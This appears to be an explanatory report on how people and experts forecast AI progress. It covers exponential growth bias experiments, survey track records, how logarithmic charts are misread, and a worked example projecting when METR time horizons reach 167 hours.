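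In Meikle's survey of 388 people, the public expected two AI milestones sooner than experts had. Meikle had predicted the opposite, reasoning that the public underestimates growth. The public saw an even chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, while AI experts had said 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, by talking so well that a questioner couldn't tell it from a person, the public said 2030 and the experts 2040. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered earlier, between 2009 and 2013, but it gives no support to the idea that ordinary people are unusually slow to expect progress.

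In another experiment, which did not involve AI, Meikle asked 455 people to estimate, without calculating, how much $1 from a bank would grow to after 20 and 40 years at a fixed annual percentage rate. Each person saw one of six rates, from 10% to 500%. At 10%, 61% of people guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. The median error for year 20 was $3.73, the same error someone would make by adding 10 cents a year and answering $3 instead of $6.73. At 50% and above, more than nine in ten guessed too low. At 100%, the median error after 20 years was about 98% of the correct $1.05 million.

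Meikle concluded that this was why people had underestimated AI. But he asked separate groups the bank question and the AI questions, so he couldn't check whether the same people made both mistakes.

### Accepting the growth and rejecting the result

In the fourth experiment, 802 people estimated how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or computers than humans, and by what percentage computers improve each year. A program then calculated what their two answers implied for 50 years ahead. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half of the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

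People agreed with the result less when computers overtook humans (4.29 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when they overtook chimpanzees (4.54), but the gap was small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. It was larger (4.31 against 4.89) among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more. This second comparison is less reliable because people picked the growth rate after learning which species they were judging, so the two subgroups may not have been alike.

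Both groups agreed only mildly. This could be reasonable, since a person can believe that computers improve by 50% a year without believing that they will do so for 50 years. That doesn't explain why people answered differently about humans than about chimpanzees, but motivated reasoning might. Meikle also acknowledges that some people may not think human and computer intelligence belong on the same scale.

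In the fifth experiment, 639 people rated statements about the future in neutral, pleasant or unpleasant versions. One neutral statement was that all cars on the road would drive themselves by 2040. The pleasant version added that passengers could sleep or watch films, and the unpleasant version added that people would no longer be allowed to drive. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral statements, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. The lower agreement with unpleasant statements may be partly reasonable, since a ban on human drivers might not happen even if the cars arrive.

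The sixth experiment, with 909 people, was the only one designed to test whether the two biases reinforce each other. Meikle described computers either helping with or replacing people in 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs in 2018. The number then grew by 50,000 jobs, 10% or 50% a year, reaching essentially all jobs in 4516, 2101 or 2055 respectively. People agreed more with the pleasant story, in which computers helped, than with the unpleasant one (4.09 against 3.48), and slightly less when growth was fastest than when it was slowest. But the fastest growth also came with the nearest date, and anyone might agree more readily with a prediction about the year 4516. Meikle's 2055 date was also wrong, since 50,000 jobs growing by 50% a year become 125 million around 2038. The gap in agreement between the two stories was not detectably larger at fast growth than at slow growth (p = 0.28),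 so he found no sign that the biases interact.

In 2024 Meikle published a shorter paper with Bryan Bonner, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, reporting two experiments on several hundred Americans. Its main finding on motivated reasoning, from a design like that of the chimpanzee experiment, is that people reject unwelcome consequences even of growth rates they predicted themselves. One question that was not in the dissertation asks people to imagine AI equalling human intelligence in 20 years and say how positive they feel. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* illustrates the bias with a penny doubled 64 times, which it values at more than $184 billion. The correct value is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

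### Forecasts of when something will happen

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggested that their forecasts could be reasonable because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

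In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the typical researcher's predicted dates for AI milestones with what had happened. Six milestones came earlier than predicted, and six came later or hadn't happened by their predicted dates, so the researchers weren't consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. They correctly predicted that AI would write a passable high-school history essay in 2023. Their errors followed a pattern by type of task. Speech transcription, simple programming and answers to open-ended questions came four to five years early, while folding laundry, telephone banking and playing the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds were late.

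Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time nine milestones came sooner than forecast and none later. The researchers also made the same mistake as Meikle's online participants, dating winning at top-level poker to 2027 although an AI had done it in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that the researchers had placed between four and ten years away.

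Alexander suggests that the same kind of expert did so much worse in the second survey because people who have no worked-out forecast name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. Someone who always said "about six years" for a moderately hard task would have seemed prescient in 2016 but foolish in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had held firm dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always named the same number of years.

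Other evidence also suggests that many researchers make up their dates on the spot. In 2016 they predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but that every occupation would not be automated until 2138, although the two events are nearly the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers in 2019. People gave dates 57% nearer when asked for the year in which an event would reach a given probability than when asked for its probability in a given year. Forty-nine people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, though a change in so small a group could be due to chance. Over the same three years, researchers moved their date for an AI-written bestselling novel from 2059 to 2034.

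The biggest timing errors have been in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that AI would prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 predicted 2037. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

Experts surveyed much later also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard problems in mathematics. Those answers came from 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). A year later, Live Science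 reported that OpenAI had published a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given that first year about 4%.

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of predicting AI progress too early. While writing his dissertation, Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said 2025 or 2030. A hundred members of the public gave a median of 2055, which Meikle presented as a sign that laypeople were behind. At the end of 2026, people still drive the great majority of those miles, and the public's date may well prove more accurate.

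People sometimes disagree about whether a predicted AI milestone has been reached. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recall that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, within a year of that article, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had caught up, according to Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so current AI models are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment represents the human forecasters in that comparison, but the objection is reasonable.

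### Forecasts of how much

In 2021 and again for 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores for dates set in advance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that their predictions were too low both times, and that AI experts' predictions were even lower.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

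| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One unexpectedly fast advance in language models would raise all four results together, so they are not really four separate surprises. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not generally underrate new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Individual forecasters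 in the tournament did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than both.

More recent short-range forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

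| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
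| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters' benchmark predictions were close or a little low, except for one overestimate. Their revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. About half of that error came from the starting figure, which was already several months old; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The rest came from growth, since their median implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold and it grew about 4.8-fold.

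A forecast that misjudges the size of a growing quantity also misjudges when it will reach a given level. Judging by their 2025 growth rate, the three companies passed $16 billion about five months before the forecasters expected. That gap might matter a great deal to someone planning a data centre, but little to a government. Errors in forecasting a benchmark score can't be converted into time this way, because the score has to flatten as it nears 100%.

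Some people overestimated the pace of progress in the same year. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its writers later checked their predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had forecast. At that pace, the scenario's events would take about one and a half times as long to arrive as forecast.

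The forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low again. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421, published predictions on 14 January. By February, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. Bettors on Manifold were nearly right. In March, they gave a 70% chance of a doubling time under four and a half months in the market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, and METR reported 3.6 months in November.

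LEAP's panel expected slower progress than seems to have occurred. In April and May, when the 80% time horizon stood at an hour and a half, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. By November the best 50% horizon was 27 hours, and the usual ratio between the two measures would put the 80% horizon between four and a half and seven hours.

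Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the rest of the year means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR published in March 2025. Compounding the old trend correctly would therefore have given the experts' median for 2026.

The panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain. Asked when models would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. But if the horizon kept gaining the number of hours per month that the experts expected in 2026, with no compounding, it would reach eight hours in 2028. Extending the public's 2026 forecast in a straight line gives 2029. Linear thinking therefore doesn't explain why the experts and the public gave later dates. Most likely they expected progress to slow down, or chose a number of years that sounded reasonable.

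### Why the low forecasts were low

Commentators often blame exponential growth bias for underestimates of AI progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes repeated underestimates to "exponential blindness". Its example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which implied that a plateau was near. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that kept to the exponential trend. But Ge and colleagues were disputing the trend itself, which is a different error from exponential growth bias.

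Forecasts were too low partly because the trend sped up. Even a perfect extension of the early-2025 trend would have been too low by late 2026. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration may be limited to tasks whose answers a program can check, since those are the easiest to train on. That would help explain why people were so surprised by AI's progress in mathematics but not in laundry.

Motivated reasoning has some experimental support, but Meikle's experiments measured agreement with statements about the far future, so we can't yet tell who was wrong. Motivated reasoning also fits the forecasting record poorly. Three-quarters of the 421 forecasters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, so they can hardly have been ignoring bad news. They still gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear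 risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that such biases have the most influence where there is little direct evidence, and that people who worry about AI are as prone to them as anyone.

It is plausible that past hype, especially the promises about self-driving cars, made forecasters more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that experts surveyed after 2016 tended to think human-level AI was further off than experts surveyed earlier did, which might reflect disappointment. But nobody seems to have asked forecasters whether past disappointments shaped their answers.

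Distrust of companies affected one forecast. Many panelists who explained their low Cybench forecasts thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny, but the companies published them. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say is coming. Distrust may also explain this gap, although an expert could doubt those predictions on the evidence alone.

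If a benchmark exaggerates what AI can do at work, someone may underestimate the score but still judge AI's usefulness at work correctly. Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmark scores, and Epoch AI thinks one reason is that they had less past data to extrapolate from. Low expectations of AI's usefulness were no safer, though, because these forecasters, who were unusually bullish, underestimated revenue more than any other quantity.

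No study isolates exponential growth bias as the cause of low forecasts about AI. Researchers would have to give the same people a simple growth problem and an AI forecasting question, tell some of them the doubling time, and check whether those who get the first wrong also get the second wrong. The closest available evidence is the written reasons forecasters gave in the 2025 survey. Many of them multiplied last year's revenue by two or three, which is the right method with too small a multiplier.

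## How charts and wording change what readers understand

The same growth in a company's revenue can be presented as a 240% increase last year, as doubling every seven months, or as a line on a chart, and people give very different answers depending on which they see. Earlier experiments found a similar effect when people saw monthly changes instead of totals, or a yes-or-no record of ice instead of temperatures. The wording of a growth rate and the type of axis on a chart also affect people's answers, and researchers have tried to teach people to cope with both.

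### Asking when instead of how many

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports on an experiment in which Schonger and Sele randomly assigned 459 participants to one of four wordings. Each wording described an imaginary epidemic by either its daily growth rate or its doubling time, and asked either how many cases there would be in 30 days or how long it would take for a million people to be infected. The 227 Swiss students who estimated the number of cases were about half of the participants.

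Someone who underestimates growth will give too few cases or too many days, and will also underestimate the benefit of slowing the epidemic, whether in cases avoided or days gained. The table shows the share of students who made these errors.

| Question | Cases, daily percentage | Cases, doubling time | Days, daily percentage | Days, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 65% | 41% | 54% | 28% |
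| Faster growth | 90% | 67% | 42% | 21% |
| Benefit of slowing the growth | 94% | 87% | 44% | 36% |

With faster growth, the country reaches a million cases in 30 days, which was the median answer with either wording. The students who estimated cases typically answered 15,000 or 256,000 instead of a million. With slower growth, the correct answer is 80 days, and the median answers were 80 in the doubling-time group and 90 in the percentage group.

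Slowing the growth delays the millionth case by 50 days. The median answer was 50 days when growth was given as doubling times and 60 when it was given as percentages, so the typical student in the percentage group slightly overestimated the delay. Students who estimated the number of cases avoided typically gave less than a tenth of the correct figure.

The median answer was correct, but a large minority of students still gave too many days. Asking for days cut the share of biased answers by 46 to 48 percentage points when growth was fast, but by only 11 to 13 points when growth was slow.

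### Why the date is easier to estimate

A student who knows that cases double every three days can work out how long they take to grow from about 1,000 to a million by counting the doublings and allowing three days for each. If she stops one doubling too early, she answers 27 days instead of 30. If she is asked instead how many cases there will be after 30 days, the same mistake makes her answer about half a million too low.

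But students who were asked for a date did better than this alone would predict. The median case estimate in the percentage group implies that the epidemic would take about 77 days to reach a million cases, and the median in the doubling-time group implies about 37 days. If students had held one fixed picture of the epidemic, those asked for a date should have given similar answers, but their median was 30 days. The question seems to have changed how they reasoned. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* points out that a question about time is a logarithmic problem and that people naturally use logarithmic scales in some settings, though this doesn't prove that they find such problems intuitive.

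A slowdown in AI progress can also be described as a lower level or as a delay. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 27 hours, and the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to seven. A year from now, the horizon would be about 90 hours instead of 270. Put as a delay, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after about 18 months instead of nine and a half. Judging by the Swiss results, more people would correctly estimate the nine-month delay than the 180-hour shortfall.

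The experiment has limits. The students answered during a lockdown, for a fixed fee, and the numbers were easy to work out in their heads. Unlike readers of a real trend, they didn't have to judge when the growth would end.

### What readers see on a logarithmic axis

METR plots its time horizons on a logarithmic axis. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted several teams to test whether ordinary readers understand such axes.

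Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 Americans a chart of US coronavirus deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw an ordinary axis and the rest a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. With the ordinary axis, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with the logarithmic axis. Some people may have known the answer from the news, so the researchers asked a similar question about an invented disease. On that question, 92% were correct with the ordinary axis and 10% with the logarithmic one, which is far worse than guessing.

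People who do worse than guessing are probably following a wrong rule. Suppose deaths rise from 4,000 to 10,000 in one week and from 10,000 to 20,000 in the next. The second week adds more deaths, but the first week's rise looks taller on a logarithmic axis because a 2.5-fold increase takes up more height than a doubling. Someone who reads the axis as linear will think the first week added more deaths.

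Scientists also misread logarithmic graphs. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Menge and colleagues in which professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately with ordinary axes than with logarithmic ones.

Romano and colleagues also asked people to predict total deaths a week ahead. They counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast. By this measure, 41% of people with the ordinary axis were accurate, compared with 30% of those with the logarithmic axis. The average predictions were 63,429 and 71,250, while the real figure was 54,256 (Romano and Sotis, 2020, *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19*). Both groups expected too many deaths, which is the opposite of exponential growth bias. US deaths were still rising, but by a smaller percentage each week, so assuming that the earlier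 growth rate would continue led to predictions that were too high.

Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also found that people made worse predictions with logarithmic axes. In one study, 266 people predicted coronavirus cases in four real countries, and the logarithmic axis increased the average error by about 14,000 cases. In another, 403 people predicted cases in an invented country, and it increased the average error by about 900. However, Ryan and Evers found no reliable difference in either study when they used the analysis they had registered in advance. They argue that this analysis was unsuitable because it included extreme answers. That is plausible, but the finding deserves less confidence because it depends on changing the analysis afterwards. In both studies, about three-quarters of the predictions were too low. The logarithmic axis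 made overestimates more common for the real countries but less common for the invented one.

### Reading a chart and predicting from it

Hutzler and colleagues found that volunteers made better ten-day forecasts with logarithmic axes, at least for the slower growth rates. At the fastest rates, forecasts were better with a logarithmic axis than with an ordinary axis that ran to 10,000, but not better than with an ordinary axis that fitted the data. The researchers had also explained logarithmic scales to the volunteers beforehand, which newspapers seldom do for their readers.

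Ciccione and colleagues varied the axis scale, the amount of random noise in the data, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that, in this study, a logarithmic axis could reduce underestimation, but people overestimated when the data followed a perfectly smooth exponential curve.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suspected the studies disagreed because some had tested how well people read a chart and others how well they predicted from it. They showed 95 Lithuanian students charts of made-up daily case numbers for three countries, with either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis.

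| Question | Correct, ordinary axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Did Spain's cases rise more between days 4 and 5 or days 6 and 7? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Readers did much better with the ordinary axis on the three reading questions and with the logarithmic axis on the prediction. The Czech outbreak was growing like Spain's but had started later. The similar slopes made this obvious on the logarithmic chart, while on the ordinary chart the Czech line was still low and looked more like Finland's.

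Many students who misread Spain's value on day 6 answered 500 for a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, so the value was about 316, and the closest option was 300.

Students also had to estimate the number of Czech cases on day 10. Their answers were too low with the ordinary axis and too high with the logarithmic one, which suggests that a logarithmic axis can help people choose the right kind of growth without helping them give the right number. A small misreading can also cause a larger error on a logarithmic axis. On a 100-millimetre chart running from 1 to 1,000, pointing 5 millimetres too high turns a correct answer of 640 into about 900. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 1,000, the same mistake gives 690. A logarithmic axis could therefore reduce underestimation but make individual answers more scattered, so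 it would look worse in studies that measure the average size of the error.

This explanation fits most but not all of the findings. Romano and colleagues' participants were making predictions, and the ordinary axis still helped them more. However, the epidemic in their charts was slowing, while the one in Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' charts kept growing.

Ryan and Evers recommend ordinary axes for most public communication. They recommend showing a logarithmic chart only beside an ordinary one, with guidance on how to read it. Showing both makes sense for AI trends, because readers need to know how large the latest change is and whether the growth rate has changed.

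### Teaching people to correct the error

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then gave their students two slides explaining the chart they had seen, along with a version with more labelled marks. The share of computer science students who read the logarithmic chart correctly for Spain's day 6 rose from 35% to 89%, while the share of language students rose only from 50% to 58%. On the chart with the ordinary axis, the correct number of Czech cases on day 10 was 640. The average estimate rose from 414 to 615 among computer science students and from 282 to 406 among language students.

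Those are large gains for two slides, but every student received the lesson and then answered the same questions about the same data. Without a group that retried the questions without the lesson, the researchers couldn't separate the lesson's effect from that of a second attempt or the extra labels. They acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted students to think more carefully. Ryan and Evers also found that teaching people about the two kinds of axis reduced the distortions but didn't remove them.

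Lammers and colleagues reported that a short warning, or estimating in three-day steps, raised people's estimates of coronavirus cases. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the step exercise with 124 German students in November 2020. All the students learned that US cases had gone from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, and estimated what the total would be after another 15 days. One group also learned that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and could write down the steps in between. That group's average estimate was 142% higher than the other group's, close to the 173% difference that Lammers and colleagues had found.

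The replication supports the effect but raises doubts about the original data. Jäckle and Ettensperger think that 10–15% of the American participants may have answered at random or without reading properly. Careless answers push the average up, because an estimate can be millions too high but can't fall below zero.

*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) compared four ways of correcting predictions of coronavirus cases in a randomised experiment:

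- Participants made the prediction in several short steps.
- Participants received feedback on their earlier errors as numbers.
- Participants received the same kind of feedback as graphs.
- Participants saw a range of likely case numbers from a statistical model.

The steps reduced the bias compared with no help, but the three other methods reduced it more. Giving people a forecast range spares them the calculation, so it may improve their answers without improving their understanding. Feedback seems more likely to teach something, but it requires outcomes that arrive quickly. People can check an epidemic forecast in a week but may wait a year to check one about AI.

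Evidence from finance is just as mixed. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* cites a field experiment on pension contributions in China in which teaching people about compound interest partly reduced the bias, and two studies of financial decisions in which teaching had almost no effect.

Schonger and Sele suggest one reason why lessons fail. A person must first recognise that a process is exponential, and then distrust her own estimate enough to calculate. People who believe that exponential growth is always very fast may not recognise it in its slow early stages, and so never calculate. Schonger and Sele therefore propose changing the information as well as teaching the reader, for example by requiring lenders to disclose doubling times and final amounts.

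### Better estimates and changed attitudes

Understanding a chart better may not change a reader's mind about what to do. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw no chart, one saw Canada's cases on a linear axis, and one saw them on a logarithmic axis. All three gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work.

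This doesn't contradict the findings about comprehension, because Sevi and colleagues didn't ask whether people understood the chart. Support also had little room to rise, since 54% of respondents gave the highest possible score. The researchers suggest that people had already made up their minds, or had seen so many charts that one more made no difference.

Romano and colleagues say that the choice of axis did change attitudes. With the ordinary axis, people were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them in the first place and less inclined to wear masks. These differences are doubtful because none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the researchers directly compared the two randomly assigned groups. Most appeared only after the researchers adjusted for people's other answers, including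 how well they had understood the chart. Because the chart itself had affected that understanding, the adjustment may have created differences that the direct comparison would not show.

Ryan and Evers have the best evidence that a chart's axis can change attitudes. Among 891 people who saw charts of real outbreaks, those shown a logarithmic axis judged the virus less dangerous, saw less need for government action, and planned less mask-wearing and social distancing. These results held in the researchers' planned analysis. The gap in planned social distancing was about half a point on a seven-point scale when the chart showed the United States alongside the ten countries with the most cases, and smaller when it showed the United States alone.

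Correcting people's estimates has had limited effects on their opinions. In Jäckle and Ettensperger's experiment, students who received help were more in favour of restricting social contacts, but not clearly more in favour of closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. Four separate tests have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% level by luck, and the social contacts result would narrowly miss a stricter level that allowed for this.

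Choices about money are better evidence of effects on decisions than stated opinions are. In *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, correcting people's predictions also made them less optimistic about the economy and less willing to invest in a risky asset. However, they made these choices within an experiment.

### What carries over to AI charts

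The experiments on wording and correction used epidemics or personal finance, and the main tests of logarithmic axes used epidemics. The most recent dates from 2023, and none used a chart of AI progress, so applying their results to AI requires some judgement.

Mistakes in reading an axis probably carry over from charts on other subjects to charts about AI, because they depend on how the marks are spaced. If a chart of AI time horizons has a logarithmic axis labeled only at 1 hour and 16 hours, the point halfway between them stands for 4 hours, but a reader who assumes the axis is linear will read it as 8.5 hours. Adding labels at 2, 4 and 8 hours would prevent much of this error.

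Better wording may help less with AI predictions than it did in the Swiss experiment, because readers who expect progress to slow won't change their forecasts much when given a doubling time.

Asking for a date also requires a threshold that everyone understands the same way. A million infections is a definite number, but "good enough to do the accounts" could mean that AI succeeds 90% of the time to one manager and 99% to another. By Ord's constant-failure calculation, their dates would be about a year apart at the pace of late 2026, even if both read the chart correctly and agreed about the trend.

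## How to forecast and report a crossing point

A forecast of a crossing point has to start with the threshold and with someone who would act differently once the trend reached it, because two managers can need different levels of reliability.

A software company might hire contractors for programming projects that last about a month. Its director wants to know when AI could do these projects so she can decide how long the contracts should be. METR's threshold of 167 hours, or one working month, suits her question. In November 2026, the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours.

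Before doing any arithmetic, she should write down what would count as a crossing, such as "METR reports that a public model has a time horizon of at least 167 hours, at 50% success, on software tasks." This specifies who measures, which models count and what kind of work is involved. It also prompts her to consider whether 50% success is enough, which it may be if automatic tests catch most failures. If she needs 80%, the crossing will come later, because METR's 80% horizons are between a sixth and a quarter as long as its 50% horizons. That adds two to two and a half doublings, or seven to nine months at the pace of late 2026.

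### From 27 hours to 167

The ratio of 167 to 27 is about 6.2, or 2.6 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will cross the threshold after 9.5 months, in September 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as METR first reported, it will cross after 18 months, in mid-2028.

The table also accounts for the possibility that the 27-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, the usual size of METR's past error bars.

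| True time horizon now | Wait, doubling every 3.6 months | Wait, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 hours | 13 months | 25 months |
| 27 hours | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 54 hours | 6 months | 11 months |

Doubling or halving the starting value moves the crossing date by one doubling time, while an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months instead of 3.6, the director waits 12 months instead of 9.5. For a threshold ten doublings away, she would wait 45 months instead of 36.

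Both errors are likely here. METR's error bars get wider as models outgrow its tasks. Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Ajeya Cotra revisited her forecasts, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the current pace. The tests behind it included only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. From May 2026, METR warned beside its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but the times people would need for them are METR's estimates.

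The doubling time has also changed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave three months for models released in 2025. The director's crossing is 12 months away if the 2025 doubling time is 135 days (about 4.4 months), and eight months away if it is three months.

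The corners of the table are less likely than the middle, since both errors would have to be in the same direction. If the director wants odds, she can copy the format Cotra used in January 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra extended the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, then raised the estimate in case the recent, faster pace was real.

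In March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at around 12 hours, she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours if anyone could measure it. METR reported 27 hours in November. That figure comes from harder tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but her January forecast is much closer to it than her March revision. One surprising measurement with an interval of 5 to 66 hours was weak evidence for quadrupling her forecast.

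The disagreement about where to start counting is bigger. Naam's figures imply that in early autumn, models at OpenAI could do about 12 minutes' worth of real internal work at 80% success. Going from 12 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings, which is 35 months at the fast pace and 68 at the slow one, so the crossing would come in late 2029 or 2032. Naam thinks performance is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, which would make the crossing later still. METR's number is the closer match if the director's projects are self-contained and come with good tests, and Naam's is closer if they are full of half-written requirements and calls to the client.

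### What could bend the trend

*The Limits to Growth* asked people who reject an extrapolation to say what will change. A forecaster who accepts an extrapolation can also list what would change the trend and work out the forecast in each case.

Growth in time horizons would most likely slow because companies run out of room to expand reinforcement learning quickly, the cause that *METR Time Horizons* gave. The most likely cause of a speed-up is AI's contribution to research, which, according to Mowshowitz, METR thinks probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Growth could also follow an S-curve and level off.

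| Scenario | Time horizon after 6 months | Wait until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 86 hours | 9.5 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 90 hours | 8.7 months |
| Doubles every 3.6 months for six months, then every 7 | 86 hours | 13 months |
| Doubles every 7 months | 49 hours | 18 months |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours | 74 hours | 16 months |
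| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 64 hours | never |

Both S-curves start at 27 hours today, growing at a rate that would double them every 3.6 months if it held. A ceiling of 200 hours delays the crossing by six months, even though it is above the threshold, because growth slows long before the curve reaches the ceiling. A ceiling of 1,000 hours would delay the crossing by only about two weeks.

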